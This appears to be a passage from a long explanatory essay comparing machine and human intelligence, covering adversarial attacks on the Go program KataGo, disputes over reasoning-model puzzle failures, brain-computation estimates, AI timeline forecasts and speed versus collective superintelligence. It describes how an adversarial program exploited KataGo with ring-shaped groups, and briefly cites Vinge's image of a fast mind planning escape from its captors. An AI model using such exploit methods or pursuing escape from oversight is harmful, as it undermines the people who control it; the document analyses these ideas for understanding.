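The last ratio is a minimum, because the solver had not finished after an hour. The added facts greatly reduced the computation needed for the search, but the growth remained because the solver still had to search.

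Another test is to change the rules or the kind of case. A stored answer is useless if the question changes. A brute-force search needs only the new rules, but it must then run in full again. An argument applies as long as its premises hold. The colour argument still works if one removes any two white squares from the chessboard instead of two corners. If one removes a white square and a black one, the argument no longer applies, and a covering always exists.

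Another test is to limit the search. Leela Chess Zero still played well without its tree search, so much of its strength must come from training, whereas GPT-5.1 played far worse without written-out reasoning. But this test does not separate learned judgement from reasoning, because a network may work out future moves within a single pass, as Leela appears to do.

### Go programs in unfamiliar positions

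Strong Go programs have failed when opponents changed the kind of position but not the rules. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, an open-source program that is built on AlphaZero's method and plays far better than any person. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacking program led KataGo to build a ring-shaped group and then surrounded it. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it.

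Extra search did not reliably protect KataGo. The attack could still beat it when KataGo examined up to roughly 10 million positions per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method and convincingly beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer tried to repair the weakness by training the program on positions from such attacks. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the retrained versions. An attack adapted to the December 2023 version won 65% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. The developer added more positions to the training, but a further attack, with a larger ring, won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits per move. These win rates are lower than those against the original program, so the training made the attack harder.

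A person who understands capture can count the empty points around a ring as easily as around any other group. The researchers say a human can handle all these positions easily. KataGo evidently did not use a rule that covers every shape to judge which groups are safe. Its search could not make up for this, because the same network selects the moves to examine and evaluates the results. A program that examined every legal sequence would detect the capture, but only if it occurred within the number of moves the program could search ahead.

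KataGo plays extremely well in countless positions it has never met, so the defeats do not show that it has merely memorised positions. The attackers could also train for as long as they liked against an opponent that did not change, an advantage nobody has had against a human champion.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles, making each puzzle larger while keeping its rules fixed. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, two rows of checkers change places. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under restrictions on who may be together. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

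The team at Apple tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and compared them with versions that do not write out their reasoning. On the smallest puzzles, the versions without reasoning did as well or better. Reasoning helped at medium sizes, and at large sizes both kinds of model failed almost every time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. As puzzles got larger, the models at first wrote more reasoning, but near the point of failure they wrote less, although most were far below their length limits. A brute-force search would have kept using more computation as the puzzles grew, until it reached its limit.

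The Tower of Hanoi has a short solution that works for any number of disks. To move n disks, the solver moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its destination, and then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it. This takes 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer. A model could have learned the rule and still fail to write out the moves correctly.

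*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the language model Claude Opus, argued that the experiments had measured this difficulty. Lawsen asked several models for a program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. The models were usually correct and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. He ran only a few trials, and the models may have recalled a program, since such programs are common in textbooks.

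Lawsen also found that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible, because Shojaee and colleagues had used a boat for three people with six or more pairs. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that with N pairs and a boat for k people, a solution exists only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. A boat for three can therefore carry at most five pairs across. Shojaee and colleagues removed the larger puzzles from their revised version. They replied that most models had already failed with three pairs, which need only 11 crossings.

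The output limit explains less of the models' failure than Lawsen first suggested. At about ten tokens per move, a full list of moves for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, and the models could write 64,000. Lawsen accepted that the failures came well before the limit, and proposed that the models were cutting their answers short. One had written that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. But Shojaee and colleagues found that on eight disks the models typically made their first illegal move around move 40 of 255, which is a mistake rather than a shortened answer.

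A small chance of error on each move can make a model's success rate fall sharply as disks are added to the Tower of Hanoi. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so a model that gets each move right with probability p completes it with probability p^(2^n − 1). If it solves eight disks half the time, p is about 99.7%. The same p gives a success rate of 71% on seven disks, 25% on nine, 6% on ten and 0.4% on eleven. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested a similar idea by asking models for the opening moves of a ten-disk puzzle with randomly labelled disks. Accuracy fell with the number of moves much as accumulating errors would predict, which the researchers took as evidence against a failure of reasoning.

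This account fits Apple's finding that giving the models the solution method did not help them, since they would already have known the method and slipped while carrying it out. But it cannot be the whole explanation. With a constant error rate, the first mistake should come after about the same number of moves in any long puzzle. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through about 100 moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve. The same model almost always solved five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs after about four moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen fewer large River Crossing puzzles in training because these are rarer on the web. River Crossing also requires the solver to choose among several possible crossings, while the Tower of Hanoi only requires it to keep following a rule.

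### Newer models on similar tasks

Later models can solve much larger versions of some puzzles. In Apple's tests, DeepSeek-R1 failed at Blocks World with about 30 blocks. In a study by Corrêa and colleagues later in 2025, leading models solved some problems with up to 477 blocks, although the two studies set up the task differently.

*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) examines how Google's Gemini 3 Pro solves planning problems. In the standard puzzles, the solver has to remove target blocks from towers and build a new tower from them. Removing each block that covers a target takes two steps, and so does placing each target block after the first. In one example, seven blocks cover one target and three cover the other, so the shortest plan takes 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 22 steps.

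When Gemini succeeded, it wrote about 47 tokens of reasoning for each step of the shortest plan, however long the plan was, or about 1,000 tokens for the 22-step example. This steady rate suggests that the model was following a procedure rather than searching through combinations of moves, because the computation needed for a search would have grown much faster. In the published summaries of its reasoning, the model also lists the covering blocks and removes them in order.

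Two general-purpose planning programs did worse than Gemini. One that guarantees the shortest plan solved none of the problems within its 60-second limit, and a faster one had difficulty at about 25 target blocks. Gemini found the shortest plan for some problems with more than 100. But the puzzles were designed so that a simple rule solves them, and a short program using that rule would outperform all three. The result shows the advantage of using a problem's structure, as the mutilated chessboard does, but it is little evidence of whether language models generally plan better than search programs.

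Bohnet and colleagues also describe Gemini's plans as matching the best possible length with "near-perfect precision", but this is hard to reconcile with some of their own figures. In the set that increased the number of target blocks, the model solved about 58% of the problems and found the shortest plan for only 21%. When the researchers put two target blocks in each tower, so that the simple rule no longer gave the shortest plan, the model still solved about 58%, but it found the shortest plan for only 10%. Its valid plans were typically 25 to 35% too long. The model's procedure still produced valid plans, but it did not adapt fully to the new structure.

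The researchers also rewrote the puzzles as abstract graphs, with no mention of blocks or towers. Gemini could still solve large ones, but in the set with increasing numbers of target blocks, it began to fail at around 90 and failed consistently after 150. Its success therefore did not depend entirely on familiar words, though they seem to have helped.

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles. Accuracy often dropped by more than half once a puzzle passed a certain size, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. They argue that genuine reasoning should get worse gradually, so an abrupt drop points to shallow pattern matching. But they also say the chance of completing a puzzle is roughly p^L, where p is the accuracy per step and L is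 the number of steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, L doubles with each disk, so this formula predicts an abrupt drop even for a solver that follows the correct method but occasionally slips.

The newest models still get worse as tasks get longer. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) asked models to write code for three-dimensional simulations in which each event triggers the next. On one set of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored roughly a fifth as high at 13 steps as it did on short sequences. Its scores fell much less when it worked through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, so the decline depends partly on the software around the model.

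Memory may be a larger obstacle than search in investigations with many stages. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) tested models on simulated scientific investigations. On those with eight stages, a strong model completed 8 of 14, while a program following a fixed script completed 13. It then tested GPT-6.1 Sol on investigations of 12 to 20 stages. In all 32 failures, the model used up its budget. In 29 of them it never filled its notebook, and in the other three it filled the notebook only after the readings it needed had dropped out of the text it could see.

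## Counting the brain's operations per second

Positions, puzzle steps and tokens each apply to only one kind of task or program. To compare a whole brain with a whole computer, several researchers have estimated how many ordinary computer operations per second it would take to do everything a brain does. Nobody can measure this number directly, so they start with a part or process that neuroscientists understand fairly well and scale up to the whole brain.

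### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Robot vision programs already did a similar job, which gave him a way to convert nerve tissue into computer instructions:

1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image.
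2. The retina processes about ten images per second, so it makes about 10 million detections per second.
3. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection.
4. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
5. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina.
6. Matching the brain therefore takes about 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

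The fifth step is the most doubtful, because it assumes that a cubic centimetre of brain does as much computation as a cubic centimetre of retina. By Moravec's figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain has 100 billion, only 1,000 times as many. If he had scaled by neurons instead of volume, he would have got 1 million MIPS, a hundredth of his estimate.

Moravec found some support for his figure of 100 million MIPS in an estimate of the brain's memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the junctions between neurons) stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte per MIPS. Many computers have about the same ratio. But one byte per synapse was a guess, and Moravec explained that computers have this ratio because it suits the people who use them. Machines built for other purposes, such as audio processors and security cameras, have very different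 ratios.

### The check against chess

Moravec also offered the match between Deep Blue and Kasparov as evidence. Deep Blue's chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS, about 1/30 of his figure for the brain, and the machine played about as well as Kasparov. Both figures could be right if Kasparov applied his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. Moravec thought this plausible and concluded that the match supported his estimate. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) added that hardly anyone else could be that efficient.

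But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. The check requires only that

brain's capacity × efficiency at chess = 3 million MIPS,

and one can satisfy this equation with almost any capacity by adjusting the efficiency. A brain of 10 million MIPS would need an efficiency of about 1/3, and a brain of 10 billion MIPS about 1/3,000. Since people did not evolve to play chess, either figure would also have seemed plausible.

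The check could have failed only by showing that Moravec's estimate was too low. If a machine had needed a billion MIPS to match Kasparov, his efficiency would have been ten, meaning that he applied ten times as much computation to chess as Moravec thought his brain could perform. The check also appears to rule out the estimate of 1 million MIPS that comes from scaling by neurons, since this would require an efficiency of three.

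Even that conclusion assumes that Deep Blue used its instructions as economically as Kasparov's brain could. Later programs needed far fewer. Hippke estimated in 2020 that Stockfish 8 could play at Kasparov's level on 68 MIPS. Substituting this figure into the equation lowers Kasparov's efficiency to about one in 1.5 million. Keeping his efficiency at 1/30 instead puts his whole brain at about 2,000 MIPS, the equivalent of two retinas. Either way, the estimate changes because programmers wrote a better chess program, with no new evidence about the brain.

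A stronger test would set the brain's efficiency in advance, perhaps from people's performance at another game, and then predict how fast a chess machine must be. This would probably be difficult, because efficiency evidently varies enormously between tasks and Moravec's derivation does not determine it for chess. He estimated that people carry out arbitrary computer instructions at under a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction per second, which puts the brain's efficiency at that task below one in 10^14.

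### Two ratios for the same match

Moravec's figures give a second ratio for the match, and it favours the other player:

| | Deep Blue | Kasparov | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions per second | 200 million | 3 | 67 million to 1 for Deep Blue |
| Instructions per second | 3 trillion | 100 trillion | 33 to 1 for Kasparov |
| Instructions per position | 15,000 | 33 trillion | 2.2 billion to 1 for Kasparov |

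Deep Blue is far ahead in positions and Kasparov is ahead in instructions, so the choice of unit alone reverses the comparison.

AlphaZero and Stockfish showed a similar reversal, since AlphaZero examined fewer positions but performed more operations. Engineers knew the size of AlphaZero's network and the speed of its hardware, but Kasparov's 100 trillion instructions per second is an estimate of everything his brain could do, including seeing the board and sitting upright. If we count only the 1/30 that Moravec assigned to chess, Kasparov and Deep Blue performed about the same number of instructions. But Moravec chose that fraction to make them match, so we learn nothing new from the match.

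### Carlsmith's four methods

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, is the most thorough attempt to estimate the brain's computation. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods.

Joseph Carlsmith gave most weight to an estimate based on the signals neurons send. Neurons send brief electrical pulses, called spikes, to one another through synapses. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes cross synapses every second. The simplest model uses one floating-point operation to add each spike's effect to the receiving neuron. Allowing up to 100 operations per spike, to cover finer details and some forms of learning, gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

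A model must also compute when each of the brain's 10^11 neurons fires. A simple unit like those in artificial neural networks, updated 100 times a second, needs about 100 FLOP/s, or 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which describes a neuron's electrical behaviour in some detail, needs 120 operations to simulate each tenth of a millisecond, or 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron and about 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain. The estimates for firing therefore span the same range as those for synapses.

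Some evidence suggests a much higher figure. One group of researchers trained a deep neural network to imitate a very detailed model of a single neuron, and the network needed about 10 million operations per millisecond. At that rate, a whole brain would need 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought simpler models were probably adequate, and several of the experts agreed, but others leaned towards higher figures or declined to guess.

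Carlsmith gave less weight to Moravec's method, which takes the computation a machine needs to imitate one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole. Newer neural-network models of retinal cells need more computation than Moravec allowed for, and the retina may differ too much from the rest of the brain to represent it.

Another method uses the brain's energy consumption to set an upper limit. Landauer's principle gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, and the brain's power of about 20 watts is enough for at most about 10^22 erasures per second. The remaining method compares the brain's capacity to send information between its parts with that of computers. AI Impacts used it to get an estimate of 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith had not checked closely.

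He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. If we count an instruction as one floating-point operation, his main range implies that Kasparov had between 3 and 33,000 times as much computing power as Deep Blue.

"Enough" means enough with the right software, which may be very hard to write, and it does not mean the minimum. Carlsmith compares the problem to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs by studying an existing bridge. If the existing bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. If it is made of steel, the question of how many bricks it is "equivalent" to has no clear answer. His estimate likewise does not assume that the brain performs anything like floating-point arithmetic.

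Neuroscientists cannot yet test such estimates even on very small nervous systems. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a map of their connections has existed since 1986, but nobody has built a simulation that behaves like the worm across a wide range of conditions. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simple microprocessor. Although they could observe every part of it, the methods did not reveal how it processes information.

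### Ten bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) measures how much information a person's behaviour carries, in bits. One bit is the answer to a question with two equally likely answers. A fast typist copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

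Other tasks give similar figures. People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded first memorise its arrangement, one of about 2^65 possibilities. A record holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 12 bits per second. A champion at memorising the order of a pack of cards reached 18 bits per second. Zheng and Meister also list higher rates, including 39 for speech and up to 50 for recognising objects, so "ten" is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

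The senses take in much more. Each cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, so an eye's six million cones can transmit about 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister therefore put the ratio of sensory input to behaviour at about 100 million to one. This ratio also depends on where one measures. They estimate that the optic nerve, further along, carries at most 100 million bits per second. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites a figure of about 10 million, scaled up from guinea pig recordings, which would cut the ratio to a million to one.

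The behavioural rate of ten bits per second and Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s measure different things, so they do not conflict. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains the behavioural rate as the uncertainty a person can remove each second about the outcome of a task, which excludes the work of choosing well. In chess, picking one of 30 legal moves conveys at most log2 30, or 4.9 bits. At three minutes per move, that is about 0.03 bits per second for both Kasparov and Deep Blue, which makes their ratio one to one by this measure.

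Most of the criticism has been about which behaviour to include. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), but said that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants and so has an interest in the matter, calculated one. If 14 groups of joints can each take ten positions, and one records them ten times a second, describing a person's posture takes

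14 × log2 10 × 10 = 465 bits per second.

This calculation treats every position as equally likely and independent of the others. Joints move together and mostly continue their current motion, so the true figure for posture is lower, though it could still be well above ten. Zheng and Meister avoided the same mistake with the typist by using the predictability of English instead of counting keys.

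Zheng and Meister discuss unconscious processing, but their main example concerns learning. Kittens raised among vertical stripes adapted to a world with a range of angles of about 40 degrees instead of 180, which amounts to only log2(180/40), or about two bits. This example does not answer an objection about walking. But they also distinguish an "outer" brain, which handles fast sensory and motor signals, from an "inner" brain, which controls behaviour with a few bits at a time. Their limit is most convincing for the inner brain. Anthony Zador, another neuroscientist, described the limit to Scientific American as a speed limit on conscious thought.

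### Forecasts based on parity

Moravec wanted an estimate of the brain's computation so he could predict when machines would match people. In 1988, he expected this to happen around 2010. In 1998, he expected the necessary hardware to become cheap in the 2020s.

Moravec cared about cheap hardware because he thought researchers could make little progress without it. In the mid-1960s they used computers costing $10 million, and by the late 1980s they used workstations costing $10,000. Budgets fell as fast as prices, so for about thirty years a typical AI program ran on about 1 MIPS, which Moravec estimated was barely the power of an insect. Chess programs were an exception because computer companies paid for special machines. Moravec thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once a brain's worth of computation cost about $1,000.

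The inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by multiplying 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations per second for each. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed around 2020 and machines to reach human-level intelligence by 2029. Both men recognised that the hardware would also need suitable software, and gave further reasons to expect that software to be developed.

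Even a perfect forecast of computer prices would leave it uncertain when computers will match the brain. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second covers a factor of 10,000, or about 13 doublings. Moravec reported that computing power per dollar had doubled every two years for decades and was doubling every year by the late 1990s. At those rates, uncertainty about the brain alone shifts the date by 13 to 27 years.

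In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train a human-level system, as well as to run one. She used several biological comparisons, which she called anchors. The smallest is the computation a person's brain performs while they grow up. At Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, a billion seconds, or about 32 years, comes to 10^24 operations. The largest is the computation in all the brains that evolved before ours, which she put at about 10^41. The others fall between these and combine brain size with what researchers know about training neural networks.

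Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them with forecasts of hardware prices, better algorithms and spending. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay *Biological Anchors* (2022), she estimated a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, objected to the whole approach, from Moravec onwards. He argued that machines and brains use computation so differently that the amount a brain uses is almost no guide to the amount a machine will need. He compared computation to energy: the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year in which engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought nobody can know how much computation such a system will use until someone knows how to build it. He also thought Cotra's dates were too late.

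Defenders of Cotra's report replied that it was meant to give an upper bound on the date of human-level AI. If known training methods would work given enough computation, human-level AI should arrive no later than when that much computation becomes affordable, and any better method would bring it sooner. This answers the 20-watt example, because researchers have methods for turning computation into trained networks, but nobody has described a method for turning 20 watts into intelligence.

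The bound still depends on the assumption that known methods would work at some affordable scale, and Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could quantify that scale. A forecast used only as an upper bound is also hard to refute, like Moravec's check, because an early arrival always fits it. Cotra's probabilities are easier to test, since she gave only a 10% chance of arrival by 2031 and an arrival by then would count against them.

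### Hardware parity by 2026

Moravec's hardware forecast was good. Carlsmith noted that in 2020 a processor capable of about 10^14 FLOP/s cost around $10,000. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers, went on sale in 2022 for $1,599, or less than $1,000 in 1997 dollars, and has a peak speed of about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s. That speed is close to Moravec's figure for the brain, and the card arrived at the price he specified and in the decade he predicted.

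The memory comparison depends on how one estimates the brain's capacity. The card has 24 gigabytes, about 1/4,000 of the 100 million megabytes that Moravec attributed to the brain. But Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who absorbed 10 bits per second for a hundred years without sleeping would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. A generous allowance for the genome brings the total to about 5 gigabytes, and the card could store nearly five times that much.

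The card did not provide humanlike intelligence. The most capable AI systems of 2026 depend on training that needed thousands of processors, and Moravec's comparison left out this computation. He had expected large computers to train programs that smaller machines would then run, but he based his predicted date on the smaller machines.

Companies rarely publish the size of their newest models, so the example here is an older one, DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token. At two operations per parameter, writing 30 tokens a second takes about 2.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s. This is less than Deep Blue's 3 trillion instructions per second and about a fifth of the low end of Carlsmith's range.

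Its developers trained the underlying model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total was

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 operations,

or about three human lifetimes at 10^15 FLOP/s. Epoch AI, which tracks the computation behind AI models, has estimated about 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, also from 2025. That is 500 lifetimes, but still far below the 10^41 of the evolutionary anchor.

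Matching a human lifetime of computation did not make DeepSeek-R1 as capable as an adult at every task. It outperformed most people at some mathematics and programming, but it failed at stacking puzzles with about 30 blocks. A model and a person can also use similar amounts of computation to learn from very different amounts of language. Xie and Alanwar report that people take in between 30 million and 400 million words by the age of 20, three to five orders of magnitude less than a large language model.

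Cotra's decision to change the question has held up better than her median date. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) says that her report anticipated how much AI would improve with scale, and that most of its disputed assumptions have proved correct. But it considers a forecast centred on the 2050s no longer plausible, and says current opinion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. These earlier dates fit the defenders' description of her estimate as an upper bound, and support Yudkowsky's view that her dates were too late. The progress since her report does not support his claim that the amount of computation was uninformative, since much of it came from training with more computation.

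Hardware comparisons were most useful for showing what researchers could not yet do. Moravec found that 1 MIPS was enough to follow a white line in live video, but following a road took about 100 MIPS. A laboratory with 1 MIPS could therefore expect to fail at automated driving, however good its ideas were. Comparisons with the brain were much less useful for predicting which abilities would appear once the hardware was sufficient.

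Machines still perform unevenly in vision and robotics, where Moravec began. In 2026 Xie and Alanwar tested models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. One design completed the instructed task in 97% of trials when only the instruction identified the task. But in scenes where the layout alone identified the task, it never followed a changed instruction. More operations per second would probably not have helped, because the model could get the right answer from the layout in training and had not learned to use the instruction in those scenes.

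## Whether speed or numbers can stand in for quality

Once a machine can do what a mind does, better hardware can run it faster or run more copies of it. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) doubted that speed alone would change what a mind could understand. He imagined a dog's mind running very fast and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take less than nine hours.

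Vinge still thought speed mattered a great deal. A prisoner who thought a million times faster than his captors could do ten years of escape planning in about five minutes of their time. Vinge called a mind that is merely faster than ours "weakly superhuman", and thought "strong" superhumanity would be profoundly different.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar distinction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, though it need not be faster at the work they can do. In *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter, Katja Grace compares the three to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better ones.

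Anyone who converts speed or numbers into intelligence assumes that, for any task a stronger mind can do, there is some number n such that a weaker mind can do it when it runs n times as fast, or when n copies work on it. In chess, Stockfish 3 could match Stockfish 13 with about 32 times the computation, but Shannon's program that picks moves at random would not play any better if it ran faster.

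*Intermediate Superintelligence* explains both results with a model in which people break a complex task into steps simple enough to carry out directly. If a weaker programmer's plan has twice as many steps and each step takes twice as long, the project takes four times as long, and a fourfold increase in speed makes up for the difference. But if one necessary step is beyond the programmer's ability, the programmer can't finish the project at any speed.

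One could object that, with unlimited time and paper, anyone who can follow simple rules could carry out any computer program by hand, including a simulation of John von Neumann's brain. Yudkowsky replies that a person who cannot learn linear algebra could complete this simulation and still not understand linear algebra. If a brain performs 10^15 operations per second, as Carlsmith estimates, a person doing one operation per second would also need 32 million years to simulate one second of von Neumann's thought. Someone would also have to supply the program. So a suitable n may exist in principle but be too large to matter.

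### Kasparov versus the World

In 1999 Kasparov played a game over the internet against a "World Team" that anyone could join. More than 50,000 people took part, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Four young chess stars recommended moves, and a grandmaster commented on the game. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

Yudkowsky used the game to estimate how well human intelligence scales with numbers. At about 10^14 synapses per brain, the 5,000 voters had 5 × 10^17 in total, which he rounded to 10^18. He thought they played far better together than their best members could have played alone, but Kasparov still beat them with 10^14.

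He gave several reasons why groups of people scale badly. Many of the voters were too weak to add much to the analysis, and the stronger players could not copy their skill to them. A player who had analysed part of a position could not copy that state of mind to a hundred others, have each explore a variation, and then combine the results. Players had to explain their ideas in words, and each reader had to reconstruct the thought. Copies of an AI system might avoid some of this duplicated work, so a poor result for people does not imply an equally poor one for machines.

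In a later correction, Yudkowsky acknowledged that the evidence was substantially weaker because Kasparov had been reading the team's forum during the game, while the team had no access to his thinking.

The synapse count also leaves out the chess programs the team used, and it doesn't account for how much of the coordination a few people did. Irina Krush, one of the young advisers, collected suggestions and refutations from the forum in a single tree of variations, and the team followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. The effective number of minds was therefore probably much smaller than 5,000. The result was also close. Later computer analysis showed that the position was still a draw after the team's 50th move, and that the team made the losing mistake on move 54.

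A larger crowd did better in 2025, when it drew a 32-move game against Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player. *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* (TarjeiJS) reports that the team cast 508,000 votes. That is about 16,000 per move, roughly three times as many as Kasparov faced. The game lasted six and a half weeks (Michigan Public, 2025).

Numbers alone may not explain the draw. The team had five coaches, and the game used a form of chess that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. Other results show no clear trend with crowd size. *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* notes that Viswanathan Anand beat a crowd of about 70,000 players in 2024. Carlsen drew with an online crowd in 2002, when he was 11, and beat another in 2014.

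The 2025 crowd also came close to losing early. On the fifth move, 35% of voters chose a move that would have lost a piece, and it came within about 700 votes of being played. A vote removes errors that people make independently, but it doesn't help when more people choose a tempting mistake than the right move.

### Steps that have to happen in order

Adding people speeds up a project only if they can work at the same time. Some steps depend on the results of earlier ones, and Yudkowsky calls the length of the longest such sequence "serial causal depth". He quotes a software industry saying that nine women cannot produce a baby in one month. He also points out that Intel did not hire twice as many researchers to produce new chip generations twice as fast. Presumably it expected its most valuable discoveries to depend on others that nobody had made yet.

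Neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, so anything a person does in one second can involve at most about 100 steps in sequence. Yudkowsky credits this "hundred-step rule" to Feldman and Ballard (1982). Under this rule, Kasparov could not have examined millions of chess positions per second one after another. But each step can involve billions of neurons working at once, so he could have done a great deal of recognition in parallel.

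A neuron can fire about nine million times in a day, while Yudkowsky estimated that a processor from 2013 could perform about 10^14 steps in sequence in that time, about ten million times as many. Bostrom put the speed advantage of artificial components at a million in an essay for Edge and at ten million in his book. These ratios do not measure the relative speed of thought, because a computer may need many steps to reproduce one firing of a neuron. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* suggests that deciding whether a neuron fires should take at most about a thousand transistor switches in sequence. If it takes a thousand, an advantage of ten million falls to ten thousand.

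Grace argues that a fast mind can do almost anything a group can, since it can take the group's subtasks one at a time and needs to communicate less. But a group cannot always do what a fast mind can. For example, a person who worked ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching separately would find it only somewhat sooner. Groups benefit from varied knowledge and approaches, but Grace thinks a single fast system could have these too.

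Machines also lose efficiency when they divide work, even when every part is equally capable. Stockfish has to search twice as much when it runs on 64 threads, so those threads are worth about 32. This loss is much smaller than the World Team's appears to have been.

The evidence from science is harder to interpret. Yudkowsky thinks scientific progress depends far more on time than on the number of scientists. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 5*, Phil Goetz reported that significant advances per scientist had fallen by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, though he had not published the analysis. He blamed limited attention, because a scientist can read only so many papers, however many are written. Other participants replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One who had worked on the material graphene said the first experiments were simple enough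 for many laboratories to repeat, but each later one was much harder.

Goetz's figures fit both explanations. Harder problems would slow down copies of an AI system as well as people, but limited attention might not slow the copies if they could share what they had learned more efficiently than scientists do.

### Many attempts at one problem

Numbers are most useful when many copies can try the same problem and a single success is enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

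1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Chance per attempt | 100 attempts | One million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.0001% | 0.01% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts give a better than even chance of at least one success. If the chance is one in a million, it takes about 693,000 attempts to reach 50%, and if it is zero, no number of attempts will help. Vinge's question about the dog can be restated as whether its chance of a human insight is tiny or zero.

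Finding a right answer also does not help unless someone can recognise it. Suppose a model produces 100 answers, each with an independent 1% chance of being right. The list has a 63% chance of containing a right answer, but an answer picked from it at random has only a 1% chance of being right.

Recent experiments with language models show how large this gap can be. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one answer is right. On a set of hard problems, doubling the number of answers per problem from 8 to 16 raised coverage from 60.3% to 68.9%. But when a trained verifier helped choose the final answer, accuracy rose only from 37.9% to 38.0%, so almost none of the gain in coverage carried over to the final answers.

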